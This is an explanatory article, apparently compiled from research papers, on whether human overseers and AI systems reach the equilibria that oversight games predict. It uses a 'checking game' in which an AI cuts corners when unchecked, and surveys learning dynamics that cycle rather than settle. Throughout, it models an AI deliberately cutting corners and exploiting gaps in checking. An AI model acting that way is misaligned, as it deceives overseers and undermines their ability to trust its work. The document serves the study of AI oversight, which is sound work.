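# Do human overseers and trained AI systems reach the equilibria that oversight games predict?

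## What an oversight game predicts and what reaching the prediction means

An oversight game is a mathematical model of supervision with two players, a human overseer and an AI system. Each player chooses a strategy, such as how often the overseer inspects the system's work or how often the system does that work badly, and each player's outcome depends on both choices. The game's prediction is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player would gain by changing only their own. John Nash introduced the idea in 1950.

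Human oversight can be modelled as a game because the overseer and the AI system may each affect what the other does. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework that draws on computer science, psychology and law, defines human oversight as deliberate human activity meant to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. This activity takes time, and whether the time is well spent depends on the system's behaviour, which may in turn depend, through training, on how often somebody checks it. Recent papers model this interaction in different ways. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), the AI chooses whether to act on its own or ask, and the human chooses whether to trust or oversee, but the human cannot override an action if the AI did not ask about it. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) gives each side private information and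 lets both revise their beliefs after every round.

At an equilibrium, neither of two such players would gain by changing strategy alone. Whether they reach it is a separate question that needs different evidence. A safety case that argues "at equilibrium the system behaves well" is therefore open to any doubt about whether an actual person and an actual trained model are at or near equilibrium.

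### Drawing the game and solving it

Many of these models take the form of a multi-agent influence diagram, or MAID. Koller and Milch (2001) set out the format in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, followed by a journal version with the same title (Koller and Milch, 2003). A MAID has three kinds of node: ovals for chance events, rectangles for decisions, and diamonds for utilities, which are the payoffs each player tries to maximize. An arrow into a chance or utility node means that its probability or payoff depends on the node at the other end. An arrow into a decision node shows something the player knows when making that decision.

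A missing arrow into a decision therefore means that the decision-maker doesn't observe that variable. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a hiring algorithm whose objective is to hire hard-working staff but which observes only whether an applicant went to university. The diagram has an arrow from the applicant's temperament to the applicant's decision about going to university, but none to the algorithm's decision.

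A player's strategy assigns a decision rule to each of that player's rectangles: for everything the player might know at that point, a probability for each action. Once every rectangle has a rule, the diagram is an ordinary network of linked probabilities, and one can read each player's expected payoff off it. The rules form a Nash equilibrium when, for every player *i* and every other strategy that *i* could adopt,

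U*ᵢ*(*i*'s strategy, the others' strategies) ≥ U*ᵢ*(*i*'s alternative, the others' strategies).

In words, each player's strategy is a best response to the rest.

To find such a set of rules, Koller and Milch first work out which decisions rely on which. In their example, Alice decides whether to poison a tree that blocks her view of the sea. Her neighbour Bob, who can tell only whether the tree is getting sick, decides whether to call a tree doctor. Alice then decides whether to build a patio. Bob can choose well without knowing Alice's rule for poisoning, because the poisoning affects what he cares about only through the tree's health, which he observes. The algorithm therefore fixes Bob's rule first, then Alice's rule for the patio, then her rule for the poisoning. Where decisions rely on each other in a loop, the algorithm solves them together with a general-purpose game solver. This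 approach can greatly reduce the computation needed. It took about an hour and 21 minutes to solve a game with 34 landowners along a road, whose full game tree has 3⁶⁸ end points.

Some Nash equilibria rest on threats that nobody would carry out. In an example from Hammond and colleagues, two taxis choose in turn between an expensive hotel and a cheap one next door. If the second taxi plans to park at the expensive hotel whatever the first does, the first does best at the cheap one, and neither gains by changing its plan. But if the first did take the expensive hotel, the second would drop its plan, because it would earn 3 at the cheap hotel and only 2 beside its rival. A subgame perfect equilibrium excludes such threats by requiring the players' decision rules to form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, meaning every part of the game that one can solve on its own. The 2021 algorithm finds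 these equilibria by starting from the innermost subgame, fixing the best rules there, treating those decisions as chance events, and moving outward.

### The checking game

In the smallest oversight game worth studying, the overseer decides whether to check a piece of work, and the AI decides whether to comply with its instructions or cut a corner. The overseer loses 1 if she checks, whatever she finds, and 5 if she fails to check a cut corner. The AI gets 0 for complying, 2 for a cut corner that goes unchecked and −6 for one that she checks. In each cell below, the overseer's payoff comes first.

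| | AI complies | AI cuts a corner |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer checks | −1, 0 | −1, −6 |
| Overseer does not check | 0, 0 | −5, 2 |

The game's multi-agent influence diagram (MAID) has two rectangles for the decisions and two diamonds for the payoffs, with arrows from both decisions to both payoffs. No arrow joins the decisions, because neither player sees the other's move before choosing. Koller and Milch include a diagram of this shape among their simple examples. The best choice for each player depends on the other's strategy, so their algorithm can't split the game into smaller parts. Subgame perfection rules out no equilibria here, because the game has no smaller subgames.

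No pair of fixed actions is stable. If the overseer never checks, the AI gains by cutting corners. If the AI cuts corners, she gains by checking. If she checks, the AI gains by complying, and if it complies, she gains 1 by not checking. Any equilibrium must therefore use mixed strategies, in which a player chooses among actions with fixed probabilities. A player will mix only when both actions have the same expected payoff, and this condition determines the probabilities.

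If the overseer checks with probability *p*, the AI's average payoff is 2(1 − *p*) − 6*p* for cutting a corner and 0 for complying. These are equal at *p* = 1/4. If the AI cuts corners with probability *q*, checking lowers the overseer's payoff by 1 and not checking lowers it by 5*q* on average. These are equal at *q* = 1/5. At any other value of *p* or *q*, one player has a strict preference and the cycle described in the previous paragraph starts again, so the equilibrium is unique. In equilibrium, the overseer checks a quarter of the time and the AI cuts corners a fifth of the time, so 3/4 × 1/5 = 15% of all actions are cut corners that nobody catches.

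If the AI's penalty rises from 6 to 18, the AI's condition becomes 2(1 − *p*) − 18*p* = 0, and checking falls to 1/10. The penalty does not appear in the overseer's condition, so the AI still cuts corners one time in five. With fewer checks, undetected corner-cutting rises to 18%. Reducing the overseer's payoff loss per check from 1 to 0.5 instead halves corner-cutting to 1/10.

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, derive the same structure for a "solver" model that answers questions and an "auditor" model that decides whether to inspect the answers. In their formulas, how often the solver behaves well depends only on the auditor's payoffs, and how often the auditor inspects depends only on the solver's. With suitable numbers, the formulas give exactly the 1/4 and 1/5 of the checking game. They conclude that stronger penalties deter misbehaviour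 but also weaken the incentive to audit.

The model's most distinctive prediction, the one about penalties, holds only after both players have adjusted to the new penalty. Suppose the penalty rises to 18 and the overseer, out of habit, keeps checking a quarter of the time. Cutting a corner now loses the AI 3 on average, so its best response is always to comply. The higher penalty therefore works perfectly until the overseer adjusts. To reach the equilibrium, she has to notice that her checks find nothing and check less often, and the AI has to respond to that change.

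The equilibrium also depends on who moves first. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player, the leader, chooses first, knowing that the other will best respond. If the overseer could commit to checking just over a quarter of the time, the system's best response would be to comply, and her expected loss would be about 0.25 per action, compared with 1 in the Nash equilibrium.

### What the calculation leaves out

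In the derivation above, an analyst who could see all the payoffs solved two equations. The derivation does not describe what the players do over time. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) acknowledges that game models traditionally leave the solving procedure outside the model. Its own extension, the mechanised MAID, adds a node for each decision rule and a "rationality relation" that lists the rules a player might adopt given everyone else's. This makes the assumption of best response visible and lets an analyst replace it with another. But the rationality relations are still conditions that the rules must jointly satisfy. They do not specify the order in which players revise their rules or how much they change them each time.

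The checking game shows why we can't assume that players will reach the equilibrium. If the AI cuts corners exactly a fifth of the time, the overseer has an average loss of 1 whether she checks always, never or a quarter of the time, so her own payoffs give her no reason to pick a quarter. The equilibrium requires a quarter because that rate makes the AI indifferent, and it requires the AI to cut corners a fifth of the time because that rate makes her indifferent. Agarwal and colleagues note that the mixed equilibrium of their game is in general "not a stable attractor", and that adjusting the models' weights may not be able to produce it.

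The standard set-up also assumes that every player knows the game's parameters, here 1, 5, 2 and 6. Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward point out in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* that ordinary MAIDs cannot in general represent players who hold different beliefs about which game they are in. Such a difference arises when an overseer misjudges what a model gains from a shortcut.

Some games have no equilibrium of the usual kind. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) describes a coin-matching game in which Bob must submit a move in advance and confirm it on the day, forfeits if the two differ, and cannot remember what he submitted. If he randomises separately at each decision, the game has no Nash equilibrium. It has one if he can randomise once at the outset and stick to the resulting plan. The checking game avoids this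 problem because each player decides only once, but the problem may arise in richer models of AI systems that start each session with no memory of the last.

### Four things "reaching equilibrium" can mean

The most demanding reading is convergence of play, in which both sides' behavior settles. The overseer checks a random quarter of actions, the AI cuts corners on a fifth of all actions, and these rates stay the same from month to month. The 15% figure applies to any given week only on this reading.

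A weaker reading requires only that average behavior match the equilibrium. The overseer might check everything for a while and then nothing, with the AI turning careful and careless in response. Simple learners can circle an equilibrium this way without approaching it. If the overseer's long-run checking rate still comes to a quarter and the AI's corner-cutting rate to a fifth, theorists call this time-average convergence. It is a poor safety guarantee because the averages don't determine how much corner-cutting goes undetected. Suppose the overseer checks 25 of 100 actions and the AI cuts corners on 20. If all 20 are among the checked actions, none goes undetected, but if all 20 are among the unchecked actions, they all do. Undetected corner-cutting can therefore be anywhere from 0 to 20% of actions while the averages match the equilibrium.

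Play may also come close to the equilibrium and stay close, though what counts as close depends on the measure. A common one is exploitability, the amount a player could gain by switching to a best response to the other's current play. Suppose the overseer checks 24% of the time, one percentage point below the equilibrium rate. Cutting corners then earns the AI only 0.08 more per action than complying, so an AI that cuts corners on one action in five has almost no reason to change. Yet its best response is to cut corners every time. Whether a learner moves all the way to that response or doesn't react to so small a difference depends on how it learns, and can't be determined from exploitability.

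The last reading concerns games with more than one equilibrium, where play may settle on the wrong one. The checking game cannot illustrate this because it has only one equilibrium. *Attaining Human's Desirable Outcomes in Human-AI Interaction via Structural Causal Games* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives a household example. A person and a robot can take out the trash together, for a payoff of 2 each, or the robot can cook while the person hires outside help, for a payoff of 1 each. Both arrangements are Nash equilibria. A pair that has drifted into the worse one stays there because neither party gains by switching alone. Equilibrium selection is the question of which equilibrium the players reach, and an outcome's basin of attraction is the set of starting points that lead to it. Liu and colleagues propose fixing the robot's policy in advance and letting the person observe it, which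 makes the robot something like a Stackelberg leader.

### Who adapts, and how

Representing both players in an oversight game the same way is slightly misleading, because they change by very different means. An AI model changes mainly in training. Developers let it act, score the results and adjust its weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely, then repeat. Agarwal and colleagues say a model has an incentive towards a behaviour when the training signal raises that behaviour's probability, whether or not the model reasons about rewards. The AI's payoff of 2 for cutting a corner unchecked need not have been set by anybody. Agarwal and colleagues treat it as a by-product of ordinary training on human feedback, which can favour a plausible wrong answer over an admission of uncertainty.

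A deployed model can also adjust within a session. Its weights don't change, but its next action depends on the text in its context, including any sign that a reviewer has rejected its last attempt. That adjustment is lost when the session ends, unless the system stores a memory.

A human overseer learns from experience, which she gets less reliably than the payoff table suggests. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people supervising AI agents, participants ran tests and inspected outputs but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. Their confidence stayed flat across tasks, while their success at detecting defects varied a great deal. Such an overseer experiences the table's loss of 5 late or not at all, and a check that finds nothing looks the same to her whether or not there is a defect.

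To put a number on this, suppose a check catches only half of the cut corners, and the overseer still loses 5 for each one she misses. In the new equilibrium, she checks 50% of the time, the AI cuts corners 40% of the time, and 30% of all actions are undetected cut corners, twice the original figure. But to reach that equilibrium, she would have to know how weak her checks are. If she believes they are perfect and keeps checking one action in four, she catches only one cut corner in eight. Cutting corners then gains the AI an average of 1 per action, and its best response is to do so every time.

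Much oversight follows fixed rules rather than what individual overseers learn. An organisation may require review of every tenth change, and that rate stands until somebody rewrites the rule. Habit can also keep an overseer's checking rate the same through many rounds of model training. In either case, only the model is adapting until the checking rate changes.

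## Two simple learners in the checking game

Now suppose both sides adapt. A simple learner shifts towards whichever action currently has the higher expected payoff, and shifts faster when the difference is larger. That is, it follows the gradient of its expected payoff. It doesn't calculate an equilibrium or forecast what the other side will do.

As before, *q* is the rate at which the AI cuts corners and *p* is the rate at which the overseer checks. Cutting a corner earns the AI 2 − 8*p* more than complying, so *q* rises when she checks less than a quarter of the time and falls when she checks more. Checking earns the overseer 5*q* − 1 more than not checking. If both sides learn at the same speed,

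d*q*/d*t* = 2 − 8*p* and d*p*/d*t* = 5*q* − 1.

Both expressions are zero only at the equilibrium, *q* = 0.2 and *p* = 0.25. To see what happens elsewhere, take

H = 5(*q* − 0.2)² + 8(*p* − 0.25)²,

which measures how far play is from equilibrium. Its rate of change is 10(*q* − 0.2)(2 − 8*p*) + 16(*p* − 0.25)(5*q* − 1). The first term equals −80(*q* − 0.2)(*p* − 0.25) and the second equals +80(*q* − 0.2)(*p* − 0.25), so they cancel and H never changes. Play moves around an ellipse centred on the equilibrium and gets no closer to it.

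### One trip around the cycle

Start with the overseer checking at her equilibrium rate and the AI cutting corners twice as often as it would in equilibrium.

| Point in the cycle | AI cuts corners | Overseer checks | Undetected cut corners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 25% | 30% |
| One quarter | 20% | 41% | 12% |
| Half | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Three quarters | 20% | 9% | 18% |

At first, checking is worthwhile, so the overseer does more of it and the AI cuts fewer corners. When corner-cutting has fallen back to 20%, she is checking 41% of the time, so the AI keeps cutting fewer corners until it cuts none. She then finds nothing, so she checks less. Undetected corner-cutting peaks shortly before the cycle closes, when the AI cuts corners on 39% of actions and she checks 19%. Undetected cut corners then make up 31% of all actions, about double the equilibrium figure.

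Over a whole cycle, corner-cutting averages exactly 20%, checking 25% and undetected corner-cutting 15%. The last figure matches the equilibrium only because the two players' deviations are uncorrelated over a full turn of this ellipse. Singh, Kearns and Mansour (2013), in *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games*, proved a general version. They showed that when two gradient learners play a game with two actions each, either their strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium or their average payoffs converge to those of one. The checking game would therefore appear to be at equilibrium to an auditor with a year's totals, but one who sampled a single week could find an undetected corner-cutting rate anywhere from 0 to 31%.

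Singh and colleagues showed that play that starts too far out hits the edge of the possible range, moves along it, and leaves on the largest ellipse that fits inside. In the checking game, that is the ellipse in the table, because it just touches *q* = 0. A system that starts by cutting nearly every corner under an overseer who never checks therefore ends up on the same cycle.

The cycle persists when the two learn at different speeds. If the AI learns four times as fast as the overseer and play starts from the same point, its corner-cutting rate still swings between 0 and 40%, but her checking rate moves only between 17% and 33%.

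### Other learners that cycle

The gradient rule is only one way to learn. Under the replicator dynamics, a model from evolutionary biology, an action's share grows in proportion to its current share and its payoff advantage. Here that gives

d*q*/d*t* = *q*(1 − *q*)(2 − 8*p*) and d*p*/d*t* = *p*(1 − *p*)(5*q* − 1).

The conserved quantity is now *q*(1 − *q*)⁴*p*²(1 − *p*)⁶. From the same start, corner-cutting swings between 7% and 40%, and undetected corner-cutting again peaks at about 31%. A conserved quantity of this kind exists whenever each side changes its rate at a speed equal to its payoff advantage times some positive function of its own current rate. Basic policy-gradient training of a model with two possible actions meets this condition if we ignore noise and let the steps become very small.

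Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) proved a much broader result in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*. Their learners keep a running total of what each action would have earned so far. They choose the mixture that maximizes this total minus a penalty, called the regularizer, that discourages putting all the weight on one action. One choice of penalty gives the replicator dynamics and another gives a form of gradient learning. In a zero-sum game whose equilibrium mixes all the actions, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often, even if the players use different regularizers.

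The checking game is not zero-sum, since checking compliant work lowers the overseer's payoff by 1 without raising the AI's. But each learner responds only to the difference in payoff between its own two actions. Dividing the AI's payoffs by 1.6 makes these differences the same as in a zero-sum game, and Mertikopoulos and colleagues showed that rescaling a player's payoffs does not stop the cycling.

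*On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) points out that when each learner has only two actions, fixed points and cycles are the only possible long-run behaviours, by a classical theorem about motion in two dimensions.

### Finite steps push play outward

The equations above assume continuous adjustment. A training run updates a model's weights after each batch, and a team might revise its checking rate once a month. With a step size of 0.05, the rules become

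new *q* = *q* + 0.05(2 − 8*p*) and new *p* = *p* + 0.05(5*q* − 1).

Each step moves along a tangent to the ellipse, so it ends outside the ellipse. Multiplying out the squares shows that each step multiplies H by 1 + 40 × 0.05² = 1.1. The distance from equilibrium, which is the square root of H, therefore grows by a factor of about 1.05 per step, or about 2.7 per trip around the equilibrium.

Suppose the AI starts at 21% corner-cutting, one percentage point too high, and the overseer at exactly 25% checking. On the seventieth step, the rule would take *q* below zero. If both rates are kept between 0 and 1, play settles into a loop in which corner-cutting ranges from 0 to about 53% and undetected corner-cutting peaks at around 40%. Even the average checking rate is now off, at about 30% instead of 25%. Halving the step size slows the growth of the swings to 1.2% a step but does not stop it.

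Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, proved that this outward movement is general. Multiplicative weights is the step-by-step version of the replicator dynamics. Each round, it multiplies an action's weight by a factor that grows with the action's payoff. If an equilibrium mixes all the actions, play moves away from it and towards the boundary, even if the players use different regularisers or gradually reduce their step sizes. Cheung (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, also found that multiplicative weights moves to the boundary with any constant step size, although the continuous version cycles inside it.

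*Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2019) studies the long-run behaviour of gradient learners that keep their running totals when they reach the boundary. After a finite number of steps, at least one player at every step is putting all its probability on a single action. Each cycle is longer than the last, but the average strategies converge exactly to the equilibrium. Both learners also do well by the usual measure of regret, which is how much more one fixed action would have earned.

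In the checking game, that would mean ever longer spells at the extremes, with quick moves between them. Average undetected corner-cutting would still approach 15%, but nearly all of it would happen in spells when the AI cuts every corner and the overseer checks nothing. Those spells would take up about 15% of the time, each longer than the last, so an organisation that could withstand a steady 15% might not survive one of them.

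Both versions assume the overseer can see the AI's probabilities. In practice she sees only what her checks turn up. If she checks 25 actions and the true corner-cutting rate is 20%, she expects to find five cut corners but could easily find three or seven. Muthukumar, Phade and Sahai (2020), in *On the Impossibility of Convergence of Mixed Strategies with No-Regret Learning*, showed that this randomness can keep play from settling. They considered learners that respond to the opponent's average past behaviour and whose regret grows as slowly as possible. Such a learner has to react strongly to small deviations in that average, and chance keeps producing deviations large enough to trigger these reactions. The learner can therefore fail to settle even against an opponent who always plays the equilibrium probabilities. Muthukumar and colleagues conjecture that play diverges when two such learners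 face each other. They support this with simulations and a proof that requires an extra condition on the randomness.

### Updates that look ahead

Some changes to the learning rule do make play settle. An optimistic learner responds as if the latest change will continue. If checking has just risen from 25% to 28%, the AI responds as if it were already 31%. An extragradient learner takes a trial step, computes the gradient there, then goes back and uses that gradient for the real step. In the checking game, with a step size of 0.05 and away from the limits, the distance from equilibrium shrinks by about 5% a step under the extragradient rule and eventually by about 6% a step under the optimistic rule.

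In *Last-Iterate Convergence*, Daskalakis and Panageas (2018) used an optimistic form of multiplicative weights to extend such results to strategies confined to a fixed range. The term "last-iterate convergence" means convergence of play.

How long this takes can depend heavily on the method. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms* (Cai, Kroer and colleagues, 2024) compares the optimistic gradient rule with optimistic multiplicative weights in games with two actions each. The optimistic gradient rule approaches equilibrium at a guaranteed rate, but optimistic multiplicative weights can remain far from it for an arbitrarily long time if the equilibrium is close to the boundary. By the time play first comes near the equilibrium, one player has built up a long record in favour of one action. It keeps choosing that action while the other player changes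 strategy, so play overshoots.

One would expect equilibria near the boundary in oversight. For example, if the AI's penalty in the checking game were 198 instead of 6, the equilibrium checking rate would be 1%. A language model also turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them, as multiplicative weights does, so the slow method may be the closer analogy. *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026) reports that a forward-looking variant with a large intermediate step avoids the delay in the same game but incurs more regret.

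These methods would be hard for a human overseer to use. To follow the optimistic method, she would have to estimate the AI's corner-cutting rate twice and act on the difference. On the cycle in the table, with a step size of 0.05, that rate changes by at most about 6 percentage points a step, but the typical sampling error in the difference between two estimates, each from 25 checks, is about 11 points. Muthukumar and colleagues also found that when their learners see only actions, giving extra weight to recent observations does not restore convergence.

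The AI can move the two learners toward equilibrium by anticipating alone, but it has to look further ahead than the standard optimistic rule does. If it uses that rule while the overseer follows the plain gradient, the distance from equilibrium still grows by about 0.6% a step. Extrapolating by twice the latest change makes the distance shrink by about 5% a step. But the AI would need a running estimate of the overseer's checking rate, and its developers might not want it to have one.

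Players learn more slowly when they see only the payoff of the action they took. For zero-sum games, *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for converting learning rules whose average play converges into rules whose actual play converges. If each player learns what every action would have earned, the remaining gain from switching strategies shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T after T rounds. If players see only the payoff of the action they took, the guaranteed rate falls to about 1/T^(1/5). Halving the bound then takes about 32 times as many rounds, which is feasible for a computer but not for a person reviewing code.

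Ordinary language-model training does not include this kind of anticipation. Momentum in common optimisers adds a share of earlier gradients, whereas the optimistic rule subtracts the previous one. Cai and colleagues' 2025 paper cites work that treats alignment with human feedback as a zero-sum game and solves it by self-play. But an algorithm controls both players in self-play, so convergence there would not show that a model and an adapting human also converge.

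### Regularisation and noisy choice

Another way to damp the cycle is entropy regularisation, which adds a small bonus to each player's payoff for being unpredictable. The bonus is a multiple of entropy, which measures how evenly the player mixes its actions. If both players in the checking game receive this bonus with weight 0.5, play settles with the AI cutting corners 14% of the time and the overseer checking 36% of the time, so the AI cuts corners undetected about 9% of the time.

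This is the equilibrium of a different game. Cai and colleagues note the same limitation in the theory, where regularised learning converges quickly but to a solution of the modified game. Gradually reducing the bonus leads back to the original equilibrium, but the guaranteed rate of convergence is slower.

Play can settle when only the AI is regularised and the overseer simply follows her payoff gradient. With the same weight of 0.5, the AI still ends up cutting corners 20% of the time, because only that rate leaves the overseer indifferent between checking and not checking. She checks 34% of the time. The bonus has to be strong enough to counteract the finite steps, which push play away from the equilibrium. At a step size of 0.05, play does not settle if the weight is below about 0.32.

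Training on human feedback commonly includes a similar penalty for moving too far from a reference model, although developers vary its strength and sometimes leave it out. None of the other damping devices here has a clear counterpart in language-model training. The penalty pulls the AI towards the reference model's behaviour rather than towards an even mixture. Suppose the reference model cuts corners only 5% of the time and the penalty has weight 0.5. The trained AI still ends up cutting corners 20% of the time, but the overseer checks only 15% of the time, and undetected corner-cutting settles at 17%. Like the heavier punishment discussed earlier, a better-behaved reference model reduces checking in equilibrium but doesn't change how often the AI cuts corners.

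Noisy choice has much the same effect as an entropy bonus. Under the logit rule, a player usually picks the action with the higher payoff but makes more mistakes when the payoffs are close. If both sides gradually move towards their logit responses to each other's current behaviour, the swings die out. With a noise level of 0.5, play settles at the same 14% and 36% as with the two entropy bonuses, because the logit rule maximizes payoff plus entropy.

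This is the least demanding of the three assumptions for a human. The overseer doesn't have to forecast anything, and the rule allows for small mistakes. But she needs a reasonable sense of what checking is currently worth, including the losses from cut corners she never found, and she has to judge by recent experience.

That last condition matters because random choice alone does not damp the cycle. Mertikopoulos and colleagues' version of multiplicative weights also uses the logit rule, but applies it to payoffs accumulated since the beginning, and it cycles. A language model also samples its outputs randomly, but from probabilities that reflect all its accumulated training updates, so sampling alone is no reason to expect its behaviour to settle.

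## What learning can and cannot reach in general

The checking game has two players with two actions each, while actual oversight involves many more choices. In games of any size, players usually can't reach equilibrium by reasoning alone. Battigalli points out in the lecture slides *Non-Nash Probabilistic Equilibria* (2026) that common belief in each other's rationality leads players to a Nash equilibrium only where such reasoning leaves a single outcome. In the checking game, this reasoning rules out no actions, because every action is a best response to some belief about the other player. The usual fallback is that players will reach equilibrium with experience.

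### Fictitious play and Shapley's example

One of the oldest learning rules is fictitious play, which dates from around 1950. Each player counts how often the other has used each action so far and best responds to those frequencies. In two-player zero-sum games the frequencies converge to a Nash equilibrium. In 1964 Lloyd Shapley gave an example of a game that is not zero-sum, with three actions per player, in which the frequencies never converge.

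In oversight terms, the example involves a job with three parts, A, B and C, arranged in a ring so that A follows C. The AI cuts a corner in one part and the overseer inspects one part. She gets 1 if she inspects the part with the cut corner, and 0 otherwise. The AI gets 1 if it cuts the corner in the part that follows the one she inspects, and 0 otherwise. In the only Nash equilibrium, both choose each part a third of the time.

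Suppose the overseer has mostly inspected A. The AI then cuts corners in B. Once the AI has cut corners in B more often than in any other part, the overseer moves to B, and once her inspections of B outnumber those of A, the AI moves to C. The cycle continues through C and back to A. Each player stays on each part longer than on the previous one, because the new counts have to overtake a longer record. In the long run, each stay is about 2.15 times as long as that player's previous one. The share of all inspections so far that went to A keeps swinging between about 13% and 59% and never settles at 33%.

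In the checking game, play moved around an ellipse, but its averages matched the equilibrium. Here, even an auditor with the full record from the first day would calculate different averages depending on when she looked.

### Players who don't know each other's payoffs

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, showed that no uncoupled learning rule is guaranteed to converge to Nash equilibrium in every game, even when the games are limited to those with only one equilibrium. A rule is uncoupled if a player's adjustments depend on her own payoffs and on everyone's current strategies, but not on the other players' payoffs. Fictitious play, gradient learning and the replicator dynamics are all uncoupled.

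The core of the argument carries over to the checking game, where the equilibrium checking rate is 25% with a penalty of 6 and 10% with a penalty of 18. Suppose a rule converges in both versions, and the AI is cutting corners 20% of the time. With the penalty of 18, the rule must keep an overseer who checks at 10% where she is, because that is the equilibrium. Her rule can't depend on the AI's penalty, so it must also keep her at 10% when the penalty is 6, where the equilibrium rate is 25%. The same is true of every other checking rate that some penalty would make correct, so her rule does not correct her checking rate when the AI cuts corners at exactly 20%. By the same reasoning, the AI's rule does not correct its rate of cutting corners when she checks at exactly 25%.

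Near the equilibrium, this means that neither player's error shrinks by itself. The growth rates of small disturbances (the eigenvalues of the linearised system) add up to zero, so they can't all be negative, as they would have to be for every disturbance to die out exponentially. Hart and Mas-Colell work this out for a game in which each of three players wants to mismatch the next. They observe that the argument needs little more than an equilibrium that mixes all the actions, plus a suitable range of nearby games.

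The theorem covers smooth, deterministic rules that respond only to current strategies. The methods that damped the cycle in the checking game either fall outside the theorem or don't reach that game's equilibrium. The optimistic rule also uses the previous round. The extragradient rule uses the other side's trial step, which carries information about that side's payoffs. Entropy bonuses make play settle at the equilibrium of a different game. Zero-sum games are another exception, because a player who knows her own payoffs in such a game also knows her opponent's.

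Randomness and memory also help. Hart and Mas-Colell, in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, found that if a game has a pure Nash equilibrium, in which each player sticks to a single action, uncoupled players who experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can almost surely reach one. They describe such procedures as a search. An overseer using one would try policies at random until one proved stable, and few organisations would accept that as a way to set a checking rate.

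Uncoupled learning is a realistic assumption for oversight. An overseer can't look up what a model gains from a shortcut when that gain is a by-product of training, and a model's training signal doesn't normally include the time and effort a reviewer spends on a check.

### Does any rule always work?

Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) proved in *Nash, Conley, and Computation* that, for some games, no continuous, deterministic rule that maps the current strategies to the next ones takes play to equilibrium from every starting point. This holds even when the players know everything about the game.

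In the example, a two-player game with three actions per player, the Nash equilibria form a closed loop, while the set of all possible strategy pairs is a solid region with no holes. If a learning rule carried every starting point into the loop and play could linger nowhere else, the rule would in effect shrink a solid region onto a ring without tearing it. That is topologically impossible, so some starting points must lead elsewhere.

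The obstruction remains even if the goal is only an approximate equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount by switching strategies. With payoffs scaled to run from 0 to 1, this holds for gains up to about 0.09. Small changes to the payoffs don't remove the obstruction either.

In February 2026, Biggar and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the original theorem, set out how much it depends on its assumptions. The game is degenerate, meaning that a player has more best responses to some strategy than that strategy has actions in its mix. Almost all games with randomly drawn payoffs are non-degenerate. The theorem also uses a strong definition of convergence, which requires a single measure of progress that falls until play reaches equilibrium and has the same value at all connected equilibria, such as those around the loop.

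Without those two assumptions, convergent rules do exist. The simplest picks one equilibrium and moves straight towards it from any point, as Milionis and colleagues had noted for non-degenerate games. Biggar and colleagues add a more elaborate rule that divides the space into regions and moves towards a different equilibrium in each. Both rules assume that the equilibria are already known. Finding them takes two equations in the checking game, but no efficient method is known for large games.

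Degenerate games are also more common in oversight than the phrase "almost all games" suggests. If an AI never does anything that would trigger a shutdown, every shutdown policy gives the overseer the same payoff. Her best responses are then tied, which makes the game degenerate. Such ties arise whenever a game has moves that play doesn't reach. A result for non-degenerate games may therefore not apply to games with these ties, although the ties alone don't make the impossibility theorem apply.

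Biggar and colleagues proved that computing even one step of their rules is hard. For the rule that moves in a straight line, one step reveals a line that passes through an equilibrium, and there is a fast way to find any equilibrium on a given line. A fast way to compute the step for every game would therefore be a fast way to find equilibria. P would then equal PPAD, the class of problems that reduce to finding a Nash equilibrium, and most computer scientists doubt that the two are equal. A fast way to compute a step of the more elaborate rule would imply a different and similarly unlikely collapse of complexity classes.

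Biggar and colleagues conjecture that, in general, if some rule converges to Nash equilibrium in every game and each step takes a reasonable amount of computation, then P = PPAD. The conjecture limits only the computation per step, so it would apply even to rules that needed an enormous number of steps. Nobody has proved it. Biggar and colleagues also show that one standard style of proof, which treats the rule as a black box and queries it, can't succeed unless P = PPAD.

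These results concern rules that must work in every game. A developer with one oversight game only needs a rule that works in that game, and she can't determine from a worst-case impossibility theorem whether she has one.

### Games where simple learning works

Potential games give the strongest guarantee. In these games, when one player switches actions, a single function called the potential changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. If players take turns making switches that raise their own payoffs, the potential rises each time, so with finitely many actions they must eventually stop at a pure Nash equilibrium. Play itself converges, though possibly to the worse of two equilibria. An overseer and an AI with identical payoffs would be in a potential game, and Markov potential games extend the idea to play across many linked situations. The checking game has no potential because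 its improving switches form a cycle.

In two-player zero-sum games, the long-run frequencies of each player's actions converge to equilibrium under fictitious play and under the no-regret rules described below. The strategies used in each round converge only under special rules, such as lookahead rules.

The frequencies also converge under fictitious play in two-by-*n* games, where one player has two actions and the other has any number. The checking game is one of these. If both sides used fictitious play, the overseer's checking rate would average out at a quarter and the AI's corner-cutting rate at a fifth, although on any given day each side would take the same action every time.

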